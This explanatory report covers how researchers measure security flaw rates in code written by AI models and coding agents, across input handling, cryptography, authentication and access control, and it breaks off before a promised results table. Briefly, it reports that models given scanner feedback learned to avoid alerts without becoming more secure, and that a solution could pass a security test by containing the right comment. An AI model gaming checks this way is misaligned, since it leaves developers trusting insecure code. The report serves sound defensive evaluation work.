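# Vulnerability rates of AI-generated code in authentication, cryptography and input handling

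## What counts as a vulnerability, and what authority code can hold

AI-generated code is code that a large language model writes in response to a request. Developers use it for page layouts and sales reports, but also for tasks that a program's security depends on, such as checking logins, encrypting data and processing user input. Researchers judge how safe the code is by counting its flaws, and their counts depend heavily on how each researcher defines a flaw.

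### Bugs, weaknesses and vulnerabilities

A bug is a mistake that makes a program do something its developer did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that keeps the standard catalogue of such mistakes, defines the term slightly more strictly in its *CWE Glossary*. The exploit must also harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that the wrong person reads the data, the data becomes wrong, or the system stops working.

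The glossary gives the example of an online shop whose program assumes that customers will enter a number for the quantity of an item. If a customer types "abcde" and the page shows an error message, the shop has at most a bug. But if that input crashes the server for everybody, the bug is a vulnerability, because anyone with a browser can take the shop offline.

MITRE uses "weakness" for the mistake apart from its surroundings. According to its *2009 FAQ*, a weakness is a general type of developer error and may have no bearing on security. It can become a vulnerability when it is in a part of deployed software that attackers may be able to reach. So the same faulty lines can be harmless in a script that one person runs on a laptop and dangerous on a public website.

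Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability can depend heavily on where the code sits in a system. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the memory and hardware that every other program uses. Because of that position, "almost any bug might be exploitable", according to the Linux kernel project's *CVEs*, a page on how the project numbers its vulnerabilities, and the danger is often not apparent when a developer fixes the bug. The team that assigns the numbers is therefore deliberately overcautious, and the kernel has a very large number of recorded vulnerabilities. A member of that team added on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, that a flaw nobody can reach on one platform may be trivial to exploit on another.

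In laboratory tests of AI models, by contrast, a researcher asks a model for a function and inspects the answer, but nobody deploys it. Any flaw the researcher finds is, strictly speaking, a weakness. Studies commonly call it a vulnerability, which is reasonable shorthand as long as readers remember that no attacker had a chance to exploit it.

### CWE numbers and the OWASP Top 10

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue that gives each type of weakness an identifying number. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which text from outside changes a database query. MITRE's *New to CWE* uses CWE-798, "Use of Hard-coded Credentials", as its worked example. This means that a developer has written a password or cryptographic key directly into the source code, where an administrator cannot change it. The entry describes the mistake and the harm that usually follows, gives sample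 code and remedies, and lists real products in which someone found it. Those real cases have Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers, each of which identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability rather than a type of mistake.

The entries vary widely in breadth, from "Improper Access Control" (CWE-284), which covers many kinds of mistakes, to "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled SQL Primary Key" (CWE-566), which covers one specific trick with database records. Two competent people can file the same flaw under different numbers, so anyone comparing flaw counts from two studies has to allow for that.

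Most developers encounter these types through the Top 10, a ranking of the most serious security risks in web applications published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. For the eighth edition, OWASP (2025) sorted 248 of the 968 CWEs in MITRE's dictionary into ten categories. Broken Access Control ranks first, Cryptographic Failures fourth, Injection fifth and Authentication Failures seventh. The other six cover risks such as faulty configuration, compromised software components and poor logging.

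OWASP's ranking combines the prevalence of each weakness with scores for how easily attackers can exploit it and how much damage it does. To measure prevalence, OWASP collected test results for more than 2.8 million applications and calculated the share with at least one instance of each weakness, so an application with four instances counts the same as one with 4,000. Broken access control ranks three places above cryptographic failures, even though it turned up in slightly fewer applications (an average of 3.73%, compared with 3.80%). OWASP included two of the ten categories based on a survey of practitioners because it considers the test data incomplete, since they mostly reflect what the industry can test for automatically. None of these figures measures the chance that a particular piece of code is flawed. That requires a vulnerability rate, which is the number of flawed outputs divided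 by the number of all outputs of a stated kind.

### Four kinds of security work

**Input handling** code receives data from outside the program and must stop it from acting as a command, a query, a script or a file path. For example, when a customer types "blue shoes" into a web shop's search box, the program asks its database for matching products in SQL, a language for querying databases. In MITRE's account of an attack on such code, the program reads the text, checks it badly for dangerous characters, inserts it into the query and sends the query to the database server, which processes it. If an attacker types a quotation mark followed by some SQL, the quotation mark ends the search term early and the database treats the rest as instructions.

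**Cryptography** covers code that makes data unreadable without a key or proves that nobody has altered it, as well as code that handles keys and stores passwords. A well-built shop stores a hash of each customer's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. At each login, the shop hashes what the customer typed and compares the result with the stored hash. If the function is too quick to compute (CWE-916), a thief who has copied the database can quickly try guesses until one produces a matching hash.

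**Authentication** means establishing who is making a request. A login page, for example, checks for something only the right person should be able to produce, such as a password or a code from a phone. A login page that allows unlimited guesses has an authentication flaw (CWE-307), and an administrative function that doesn't require a login does too (CWE-306).

**Access control**, which MITRE calls authorization, means deciding what an identified user or program may read or do. Suppose a customer logs in, opens invoice 1041, and changes the number in the browser's address bar to 1042. If the shop displays another customer's invoice, authentication worked but access control failed. This flaw is CWE-639, a bypass through a key that the user controls, which here is the invoice number.

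A tool that writes code from a short request may have all the information it needs to secure the search box but not the invoice. A developer can make the search safe with a parameterised query, which sends the customer's text to the database separately from the instructions. This defence is a local check, because everything needed for it is visible in the code at hand. The invoice needs a rule about who may see what, and perhaps nobody has written it down. MITRE notes that a product's security policy is generally implicit, present only in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. Code that shows any record to any visitor would be correct in a public register of companies but would leak private data in a shop. A rule that the code must enforce but the request leaves out is an unstated policy. Automatic scanners also have trouble detecting when such a rule is missing, since the faulty program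 runs without any error.

These four headings do not coincide with OWASP's, as a few common weaknesses show.

| Kind of work | Weakness | OWASP category, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling | SQL injection (CWE-89) | Injection |
| Input handling | Path traversal (CWE-22) | Broken Access Control |
| Cryptography and secrets | Password hash that is too quick to compute (CWE-916) | Cryptographic Failures |
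| Cryptography and secrets | Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | Authentication Failures |
| Authentication | Missing login for a critical function (CWE-306) | Authentication Failures |
| Authentication | Unchecked signature on a login token (CWE-347) | Cryptographic Failures |
| Access control | Missing authorization (CWE-862) | Broken Access Control |

Path traversal is an attack in which a file name such as "../secrets" leads a program out of the folder it should stay in. The program mishandles input, and the result is access to a forbidden file. MITRE lists this flaw under broken access control (*OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025*). It splits secrets in source code between two categories, with hard-coded passwords under authentication (*OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A07:2025*) and hard-coded cryptographic keys under cryptography (*OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A04:2025*). OWASP concedes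 that ten categories without overlap are practically impossible, so two studies that both report "authentication flaws" may have counted different things.

### Assistants and coding agents

An assistant suggests or writes code on request, and a person places and runs it. It may complete a line as the developer types or answer a question in a chat window. A coding agent edits a repository (the store of a project's files and their history), runs commands and tests, and delivers a finished change with little supervision. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines it as a large language model "running in a loop with tool access that aims to complete a given goal".

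An agent differs from an editor's assistant in that it works in a loop. The editor chooses in advance which parts of a project the assistant sees. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that an agent can use tools to look for the relevant files itself. The agent changes some code, tries to compile it, receives the error messages, and keeps revising the code until the tests pass. If none of those tests covers security, the loop won't reveal a missing permission check.

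GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a commercial version. The developer assigns a task, and the agent works on it in the background for up to 59 minutes, in its own temporary environment. It can then open a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that other people can inspect before merging them into the project. In a separate guide to responsible use, GitHub warns that the agent's code may not be secure, says users should review it before merging, and lists hard-coded passwords and SQL injection as things to avoid.

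A developer using an assistant sees each suggestion as it arrives, while a developer using an agent does much of the inspection at the end, when the whole change is ready. *Agentic Education* (2026) calls this a move from driver to reviewer, and adds that the categories are converging, since products that began as assistants now have agent modes. Developers can also supervise an agent more closely by setting constraints and giving feedback as it works, as *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) notes. Agents produce a lot of code to review. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests that five leading agents wrote over six months, across more than 61,000 repositories.

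### Authority, and sorting changes by it

Nobody can read that much code with equal care, so reviewers have to choose where to be most careful. One way to choose is by the code's authority, meaning the data, keys, accounts, money and systems it can reach or change when it runs. MITRE's nearest term is "control sphere", the set of resources and behaviours open to one actor or to a group under the same restrictions. On a single server, for example, administrators might be able to create accounts while ordinary users can only create and delete files in their own folders.

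Code gets its authority from the running program and its surroundings. Ten lines that read a file have far more authority in a program that can open every file on the machine than in one that can open a single folder. An attacker who exploits a flaw often gets to use the program's authority. In SQL injection, the attacker's instructions run with whatever rights the shop's database account has. Another example is the "confused deputy" in MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*, a program that forwards a request so that it appears to be the program's own. If an internal stock system accepts requests only from the shop's server, an outsider can still get a response by causing the server to send the request.

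Authority tiers sort every code change by the authority the resulting software will hold, meaning what it will be able to do when it runs. Changes in the upper tiers get the strictest review. Official definitions of critical software use a similar idea. Three changes to one web shop show how this sorting works and where it becomes awkward.

The first change turns the "Buy" button from grey to green by altering one line of a style sheet, which tells the customer's browser how to draw the page. That line cannot read an order or move money. A mistake in it would only make the button ugly or hard to see, so a quick look is enough review. The reviewer still has to confirm that nothing else changed, because an agent with access to the whole repository may have edited other files. The review tier therefore has to depend on the code that changed, rather than on the request.

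A second change rewrites the query behind the product search. The search is meant to show public information, but its code runs on the server and queries the database. If the shop uses one database account for everything, an injection flaw in the search box can expose customers' addresses and orders, and perhaps let the attacker alter them. If the search has its own account that can only read the product table, the same flaw exposes only the public catalogue. The change therefore belongs in a middle or upper tier depending on the account's permissions, which may not appear in the changed lines.

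The third change is to the function that verifies login tokens. After a customer logs in, the server sends the browser a token, a short text containing the customer's name, an expiry time and a cryptographic signature. The browser returns the token with every later request. The function checks the signature and expiry time, then passes the customer's identity to the rest of the program. If a new version reads the name without checking the signature, anyone can write a token with the name of the shop's administrator, and every later permission check will treat them as the administrator. This change belongs in the top tier, even if it involves no more code than the change to the button.

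The case for such a scheme is that a flaw in the token function does more harm than a flaw in the style sheet, but the token function is not necessarily more likely to have one. OWASP suggests that standard authentication frameworks are making authentication failures less common, and a developer or model that calls a well-tested library has fewer chances to make a mistake than one that builds a query by hand. Even a low-risk flaw can serve as a step in a longer attack, as the kernel developer on LWN observed.

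If the upper tiers hold a larger share of the flaws than of the changes, strict review there catches many flaws, including the most serious ones. If most flaws are in search queries and other code that looks routine, the scheme still guards against the worst outcomes, but most of the faulty code gets a lighter inspection. How much the scheme helps with AI-written code therefore depends on which tiers its flaws are in.

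## How a vulnerability rate is measured

Identifying which kinds of AI-written code are most prone to flaws requires a vulnerability rate for each kind. To measure one, researchers choose programming tasks, have a model write code for them, decide which results are flawed, and divide the number of flawed results by some total. Choices at each step affect the rate. In one comparison, changing only the detector (whatever decides that code is flawed) changed the rate more than eightfold on the same code.

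In an early test, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave GitHub Copilot, then in preview, 89 unfinished programs to complete. They judged about 40% of the 1,689 results vulnerable. Later studies followed a similar method.

### Choosing the tasks

Pearce and colleagues started from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous types of weakness and wrote three scenarios for each of 18 types. A scenario is a short, incomplete program, often with a comment describing what should come next. In one, the missing code is the part of a website that removes an email address from a mailing list. No scenario contains a weakness to begin with, but a naive completion that works could introduce the one being tested. Completing the 54 scenarios yielded 1,084 programs, 44% of which were vulnerable.

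The other 35 scenarios belong to two separate experiments. Seventeen are variations on a single database task (37% vulnerable), and eighteen ask for circuit designs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware (28% vulnerable). The well-known 40% figure is therefore an average over three different experiments, and almost a quarter of the programs it covers are answers to variations on one task.

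Rates also differ widely between types of weakness. Adding up the three scenarios for each type gives these figures for some of the 18:

| Weakness | Vulnerable programs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Using a memory address without checking that it exists (CWE-476) | 58 of 66 | 88% |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 55 of 66 | 83% |
| Poorly protected passwords (CWE-522) | 40 of 61 | 66% |
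| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 29 of 48 | 60% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 33 of 57 | 58% |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 23 of 65 | 35% |
| Missing login for a critical function (CWE-306) | 16 of 55 | 29% |
| Cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as a script on a web page (CWE-79) | 12 of 63 | 19% |

The 60% figure for path traversal combines only three scenarios, with results of 17 of 18, 5 of 23 and 7 of 7. It describes none of them well, and another three scenarios could easily have given a different figure. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their samples may be too small for statistical conclusions.

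A larger sample of the same kind wouldn't give the rate for ordinary code, because every software scenario offers an opportunity for a serious mistake and most everyday requests may not. If one request in 20 offered such an opportunity and 40% of the answers to those requests were flawed, those flawed answers would make up 2% of all answers. The real figure can't be calculated from this experiment because it didn't measure how often developers make such requests. Pearce and colleagues call the scenarios artificial and point out that real code is messier and gives the model more context.

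On the other hand, 40% probably understates how many of these programs had some flaw. The researchers checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, so a login page that stored passwords badly could pass if the scenario was about SQL injection. They also judged unfinished programs leniently. If Copilot built a dangerous query but stopped before sending it to the database, they counted the program as safe.

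The choice of tasks can also favour a particular detector. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, compared sets of Python tasks using two widely used scanners, Bandit and Semgrep. One set, RiskyPy, includes only tasks for which one of those scanners had flagged a trial solution, so the scanners were bound to look useful on it. Another set, SecEvalPlus, targets many weaknesses that have no recognisable pattern in the code's text, and the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs written for it.

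Some weaknesses are excluded before any code is tested. Pearce and colleagues left out seven of MITRE's 25 types, including missing authorization (CWE-862), which they considered an architectural fault rather than a coding error. They also left out the general category of improper authentication (CWE-287) because it was too broad for concrete scenarios. These exclusions were reasonable for an experiment that examined one file at a time, but the best-known rate in the field therefore provides no evidence about whether generated code checks a user's permissions, for example before opening an invoice.

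### Generating the code

A vulnerability rate applies only to the model version, settings and prompt that were tested. Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot in 2021, so their rates provide little evidence about current products. Their experiment on prompts remains more useful because it shows how strongly the surrounding code can affect the result.

In the basic version of that experiment, 6 of 25 programs were open to SQL injection. When the researchers added a separate, safe database function to the file, none of 18 programs was vulnerable, but when they added a vulnerable function, 17 of 18 were. Copilot was built to supply the most likely continuation of a file, not necessarily the most secure one, and it apparently imitated the existing code. With misspelled words in the comments and function names, 13 of 23 programs were vulnerable. With a comment claiming that someone had fixed an SQL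 injection vulnerability, 12 of 25 were. The samples are small enough that the smaller changes may be due to chance, but the difference between 0 and 17 of 18 is hard to explain that way. A company whose old code contains many unsafe queries might therefore get less secure suggestions than a laboratory test on a clean file would predict.

Later tests, such as *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), give the tasks to coding agents and test the finished program by attacking it. The functional-and-secure rate is the share of all tasks whose solution both works and withstands the attacks. The prompt's wording still affects this rate. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised it by at least 15 percentage points for three of the four models tested.

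Chance also affects the measured rate, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Pearce and colleagues requested up to 25 answers per scenario. Others set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely continuation. Lunghi and colleagues did this, but models accessed over the internet could still give different answers, so the researchers ran those experiments three times and averaged the results.

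### Deciding what is flawed

The simplest detector is a pattern scanner, which compares code with a list of rules. Bandit breaks a Python program into a tree of calls, assignments and other parts, then checks each part. Semgrep uses rules that resemble the code they match. A rule can find MD5, an outdated hash function, just by matching calls to a function of that name. The method is fast and repeatable, and it works on code that can't be run.

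But a pattern scanner doesn't account for what the code is for, such as whether an MD5 call protects a password or labels a cached image. BaxBench, a set of tasks for building web application backends, requires each program to accept connections from any network address so that the tests can reach it. Semgrep flags that setting, so a study that relied on Semgrep would count a flaw each time the model followed the instructions.

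Data-flow analysis is more thorough, since it follows a value through the program. CodeQL, GitHub's tool for this, converts the code into a database. Researchers query the database for a path from a source, where outside data enters, to a sink, where it could do damage. In the shop's product search, the source is the customer's text and the sink is the call that runs the SQL. If the program joins the text to the query without making it safe, CodeQL reports an injection flaw. Pearce and colleagues used CodeQL where they could and judged the remaining programs by hand.

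Data-flow tools raise false alarms and also miss flaws. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) explains that CodeQL can raise false alarms by applying too strict a rule to a risky pattern, and can miss flaws that depend on exact values or on what happens when the program runs. *PurpCode* (2025) describes one program in which CodeQL reported a trivial problem with a variable but missed a flaw that let an attacker exhaust the machine's resources. Amazon's scanner CodeGuru found that flaw. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL reported 37 different CWEs in AI-written C and C++ code, while another scanner, Snyk Code, reported only 10 in the same code.

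The vulnerability rate also depends on which scanner alerts count. *The Language of Security* (2026) counts a piece of code as vulnerable if CodeQL reports any CWE, while Pearce and colleagues counted only the CWE that each scenario targeted. Counting any CWE gives a higher rate on the same code, and that rate rises further as the scanner's developers add detection rules.

To look for proof of a fault, the researcher writes the condition for it as a formula, and a solver searches for an input that makes the formula true. For example, a C program might reserve memory for *n* four-byte numbers and calculate the size in 32 bits. If *n* is 1,073,741,825, the correct size is too large for 32 bits and the calculation wraps round to 4 bytes. The program then writes more than a billion numbers into a space for one. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used a solver-based tool from their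 own company and flagged 64.8% of 250 outputs, of which Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 7.6%.

The solver proved a flaw in only 36.0% of those 250 outputs. The tool's other findings came from pattern matching. Even a proved flaw might not occur in a finished program, because the formula lets *n* take any value, whereas the rest of the program might never allow more than 100.

Researchers can also check for a vulnerability by attacking the program. A test for path traversal might request a file called "../secrets" and check whether its contents come back. Researchers hide such tests from the model so that it can't tailor its code to them. A successful attack shows that the flaw is real, at least in the test environment, but a failed attack may mean either that the program is safe or that it isn't running properly. Lunghi and colleagues note that when a model followed Semgrep's advice on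 BaxBench, it typically made the application unreachable, so the attacks failed although the code was no more secure. Some supposed security tests only inspect the source text. Wu and colleagues rewrote their tests after finding that a solution could sometimes pass by containing the right comment.

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, measured how many additional exploitable samples they could find by attacking code that scanners had passed. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples, and neither scanner flagged 654 of them. A language model then flagged 235 of those as possibly vulnerable. An agent wrote attacks on these 235 samples and ran the attacks in isolated containers. It confirmed or partly confirmed that 95 samples were exploitable, or 14.5% of the 654.

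That percentage doesn't apply to everyday code, because the samples came from collections about security, one of them made up of deliberately vulnerable programs. It also doesn't count every flaw the scanners missed, because the agent attacked only files that the first model had suspected. The same small model did both jobs and might have repeated its own errors. Neither scanner had flagged two frequent types of confirmed flaw: predictable random numbers (CWE-338) and password hashes that were too quick to compute (CWE-916). The scanners probably missed the password hashes because a program can use a single round of SHA-256 instead of MD5, which is easy to find. SHA-256 is a modern function that works well for checking files but is too fast for passwords, so a rule against its name would raise many false alarms.

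Researchers also use language models as judges. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) used GPT-4o alongside CodeQL because some CWEs are difficult for CodeQL to detect. These judges need checking too, and Lunghi and colleagues compared theirs with human verdicts. An independent judge was useful because models given scanner feedback had, in effect, learned to avoid its alerts. On RiskyPy, the feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but the judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two.

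The most convincing evidence comes from a confirmed penetration test, in which a person tries to break into a running system and reports what worked. To test access control, for example, a tester can send the same requests from different accounts and compare the responses. If one customer receives another's invoice, there is little doubt that access control has failed. But this method requires skilled labour and an application with accounts and records, which an isolated function from a laboratory test lacks. The rates for thousands of generated programs come from detectors that need less skilled labour.

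### Why scanners miss absent checks

Detectors that are easy to run are much better at finding dangerous code than at detecting that necessary code is missing. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two functions that require a login in the same invoicing application. One has an SQL injection flaw in its search, and the other returns any invoice whose number a user supplies, without checking that the user is allowed to see it.

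A scanner can find the first flaw with a rule written before the application existed, because no program should let outside text alter a query. The second function has no forbidden call and no unsafe data path. Its only flaw is that it breaks an unstated policy that each invoice belongs to one account, and a general-purpose scanner has no rule for that policy.

Searching for the missing check doesn't solve the problem either. Another part of the application may already limit users to their own invoices, so the scanner would have to establish that no such protection exists anywhere. If it flagged every lookup by number, reviewers would get too many false alarms. Scanners have some rules for access control, but these look for a common safeguard, such as a standard permission check, and can't determine whether it is the right one for the record.

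Duarte and colleagues tested CodeQL and Semgrep on 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws in 25 open-source web applications. Neither scanner found any of them. Semgrep reported 6,398 findings across the vulnerable versions, but only 66 concerned an affected file or web address, and none of those described the flaw. The applications were not a sample of AI-written code, but the scanners apply the same rules whoever wrote a program. Duarte and colleagues' own system uses a language model to infer what each web address should allow and then look for a request that breaks that rule. It found 19 of the 30 flaws, though a separate model confirmed only 51% of its reports.

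Other missing safeguards cause the same problem. *SPLASH* (2026) mentions absent input validation and an omitted salt, which is random text that a program should add to each password before hashing it. A scanner-based study will therefore undercount access-control flaws in particular, so a low figure for them is weak evidence that the code is safe. Its counts of MD5 calls and concatenated queries may be fairly complete or even too high.

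### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 tasks, for a total of 6,000 lines of code. Sixty of the programs work as specified. A perfect detector finds exactly one security flaw in each of 30 programs, of which 24 work and 6 don't. Researchers could report three different vulnerability rates from these results.

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
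| All outputs | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| Working outputs | 24 ÷ 60 | 40% |
| Lines of code | 30 ÷ 6,000 | 5 flaws per 1,000 lines |

Dividing the number of vulnerable programs by all outputs makes a model that writes broken programs look safer. A program that crashes before it reaches the database can't leak anything from it, and a program that does nothing passes every security test. Pearce and colleagues did not check whether Copilot's programs worked. If a scenario asked for a record to be deleted and Copilot's code updated it instead, they still judged the code only on whether it was vulnerable.

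Dividing by working outputs better reflects the code a developer would keep, but it makes models harder to compare because each is measured on a different set of tasks. A weak model that solves only the easy tasks might look safer than a strong one that also solves tasks where flaws are more likely. The functional-and-secure rate avoids this by keeping every task in the denominator. In this example, 36 of the 100 programs work and have no flaw, so the rate is 36%. The remaining 64% combines 24 working but flawed programs with 40 that don't work, so it is not a vulnerability rate.

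Dividing by lines of code makes needlessly long programs look safer. If another model solved the same tasks with the same 30 flaws but used 12,000 lines, its rate per line would be half as high, but its users would be no safer. In real projects, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found suspicious patterns in 9.5% of pull requests by Anthropic's agent Claude Code and 4.6% of those by humans. The difference per line was negligible because Claude Code's pull requests were much longer.

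Some studies also leave answers out of the denominator. *LLM-CSEC* divides by the number of files a model produced, excluding any it failed to produce. Pearce and colleagues discarded programs that would not compile and counted identical answers once, which left only seven programs in one of the path-traversal scenarios. Counting duplicates once can make the rate much higher than a developer's chance of getting a flawed answer. If 25 answers consist of the same safe program 19 times and six different flawed ones, then six of the seven distinct programs are flawed, or 86%, but a developer who accepted one of the 25 answers at random would get a flawed one only 24% of the time. Pearce and colleagues also reported a rate of 39% for Copilot's top-ranked suggestions, which is relevant to developers who accept whatever it ranks first.

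### Rates and shares of flaws

A vulnerability rate is easy to confuse with a share of flaws, which is the proportion of all flaws found that fall into one category. The difference is clear if 60 of the same 100 invented programs handle input, 30 do cryptography and 10 control access.

| Kind of work | Outputs | Flawed outputs | Vulnerability rate | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling | 60 | 15 | 25% | 50% |
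| Cryptography | 30 | 9 | 30% | 30% |
| Access control | 10 | 6 | 60% | 20% |

Input handling accounts for half of all the flaws because the model wrote so much input-handling code, but it has the lowest rate. Access control has the fewest flaws and the highest rate, and its share of the flaws is twice its share of the programs. A security team that wants to remove as many flaws as possible would look at each category's share of the flaws, while a reviewer checking a single access-control change needs the rate.

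The two figures can also differ widely in real data. Blain and Noiseux gave their models equal numbers of tasks in five categories, and 44% of the authentication outputs were flawed. These made up only about 16% of all flawed outputs, because code for arithmetic and memory was flawed even more often. A reader given only the 16% cannot calculate the 44% without knowing how many authentication tasks there were.

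An imperfect detector distorts both figures. If a scanner found every flaw in the invented set except the six in access control, the overall rate would fall only from 30% to 24%, which might not make anyone suspicious. Input handling's share of the flaws would rise from 50% to 62.5%. Access control would have a published rate of zero, even though most of its programs are flawed.

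## Models and coding agents tested across flaw categories

To compare vulnerability rates between kinds of code, researchers have to use the same detector and denominator. Three studies from 2026 did this across several categories. In the first, models answered short prompts and a solver-based tool checked the answers. In the other two, coding agents rebuilt parts of real projects and hidden tests checked the results for known flaws. The category rankings differ between the studies, most of all for code that manages memory.

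### Short prompts checked with a solver

Blain and Noiseux wrote 500 prompts, 100 in each of five categories, and gave them all to each of seven models. One prompt asks for a C function that reads *n* integers from a file and returns them in newly allocated memory. Their company's tool flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting programs as vulnerable.

| Category | Weaknesses covered | Flagged programs |
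|---|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | Overflow and sign errors (CWE-190, CWE-195) | 87% |
| Memory allocation | Miscalculated buffer sizes and overflow (CWE-131, CWE-190) | 67% |
| Input handling | SQL injection, path traversal and command injection (CWE-89, CWE-22, CWE-78) | 56% |
| Authentication | Password hash that is too quick to compute (CWE-916) | 44% |
| Cryptography | Weak algorithms and predictable random numbers (CWE-327, CWE-330) | 25% |

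Vulnerability rates varied much more by flaw category than by model. Rates for individual models ranged only from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Blain and Noiseux chose models partly for low cost and easy access, and left more capable ones such as Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro for later work. They expect the pattern to hold for those models too, but have not tested this.

The 44% rate for authentication comes from prompts about password hashing, login tokens and sessions, but the only weakness listed for the category is CWE-916, which OWASP puts under cryptography. If Blain and Noiseux had also counted these results under cryptography, the combined category would have a rate of about 35%, and the study would have no authentication figure. The 44% therefore does not show how often generated programs allow unlimited password guesses or fail to require a login.

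The top two rows also overlap, since both include CWE-190. Many of the flagged programs in those rows multiply a count by a size without checking that the result fits in 32 bits, and none of the seven models wrote that check consistently. Blain and Noiseux suspect that the models learned the habit from C code on the internet, most of which also lacks the check, but they didn't examine training data.

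Their tool is particularly good at finding this mistake. In a preliminary experiment with 50 prompts and five models, it flagged 80 of 87 C programs (92%) but 82 of 163 Python programs (50%). Of the solver's 90 proofs, 68 were for C. In the full study, the solver proved 1,055 flaws, so at most 30% of the 3,500 programs contained a proven flaw.

Blain and Noiseux also tried to trigger seven of the flaws they had found, and succeeded with six. One program with an SQL injection flaw returned every record in a test database, including an invented credit card number. The seventh attempt, a path traversal attack, failed because the version of Python they used blocked it. The six successes confirm that the tool can find real flaws. But the researchers picked the seven cases by hand, so the results don't show how many of the nearly 2,000 flagged programs an attacker could exploit.

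### Rebuilding features in real repositories

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the security of code produced by "vibe coding", in which a person describes what software should do and accepts an AI system's code with little review. Its benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks built from mistakes that human programmers made in 100 open-source Python projects.

For each task, the researchers found a change that had fixed a vulnerability and went back to the version of the project just before it. They used one agent to delete the whole feature containing the flaw and another to write a request for the missing feature without mentioning security. The agent being tested then had to rebuild the feature. Tests from the project's developers, some of which the researchers revised, checked whether the new code worked and whether it avoided the old flaw. The reference solutions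 average 175 lines, and the projects average 236,000.

Zhao and colleagues ran four models in each of three agent frameworks, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework solved the most tasks, 57.0%, but its code was both functional and secure on only 11.8% of tasks, so 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable. Across all twelve combinations of model and framework, 59% to 86% of working solutions were vulnerable, and none produced functional and secure code on more than 12.9% of tasks.

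SusVibes is less informative about individual categories. It covers 79 CWEs, and its cryptography group includes weak algorithms, predictable random numbers and unchecked signatures. Zhao and colleagues chart the results by category, comparing models and frameworks. They write that Kimi K2 does better on cryptographic failures and Gemini 3 Pro on access control, but this doesn't provide an overall cryptography rate to compare with Blain and Noiseux's 25%. The groups can also be very small. When the researchers divided the access-control tasks by type of application, the only non-zero results for two models were 16.7%, 33.3% and 50%, which look like one or two successes among a handful of tasks.

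The researcher Ilya Kabanov later ran the same test on newer models in *Capability Without Security*, commissioned by Checkmarx, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code. According to Checkmarx's blog post *Zombie CVEs*, Kabanov tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each in its developer's own agent software. The models produced working code for 83–95% of the tasks and secure working code for 24–36%. Between 65% and 75% of the working solutions brought back the original vulnerability.

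The gap between working code and secure working code grew from 38 to 63 percentage points for Claude models, and Checkmarx concludes from this that AI output is becoming less safe. However, the gap can grow simply because more code works. Zhao and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 78–86% of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions, so the newer models' 65–75% looks like a modest improvement. The share of solutions that were both functional and secure at least roughly doubled. Still, a user who accepts anything that works would now receive more vulnerable features, because far fewer attempts fail.

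The comparison is rough because Kabanov used a set of 200 tasks, apparently from before Zhao and colleagues finished checking their tests. Five software engineers had judged that 6.5% of the security tests in that set were tied to the original developer's fix and that another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. The researchers then revised the tests and cut the set to 186 tasks. Kabanov's figures may therefore include some secure solutions that failed a faulty test. Endor Labs, another security company, tested agents on a 200-task version and reported that about 83% of their code was vulnerable.

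Commercial interest is another reason for caution. According to Express Computer, an Indian technology publication, Checkmarx says it had no part in designing the study, running the tests or drawing the conclusions. Checkmarx also acknowledges that for some benchmark tasks the vulnerable version is the natural way to write the feature, and that the vulnerability rate for everyday code is probably lower.

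### Eight families of vulnerabilities

LSCBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, has the most detailed results by category for coding agents. It uses 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages, of which 115 are public and 35 come from Java code at companies where the researchers' security experts had worked or had found vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability is turned into three tasks of different sizes: filling in missing functions, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project, usually up to 8,000 lines. The instructions describe what the code must do but don't mention security. Hidden tests then run the original exploit against the finished program.

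Six agents each attempted all 450 tasks once, without network access and with their models set to the highest reasoning effort. Their solutions were functional on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but both functional and secure on only 16.4% (Kimi-K3) to 25.1% (Claude Fable 5). Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the study, and its model Qwen3.8-Max wrote the task descriptions and was also one of the models tested. It came third, so there is no obvious sign that it benefited.

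Wu and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities into eight families. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the vulnerability rate among working solutions.

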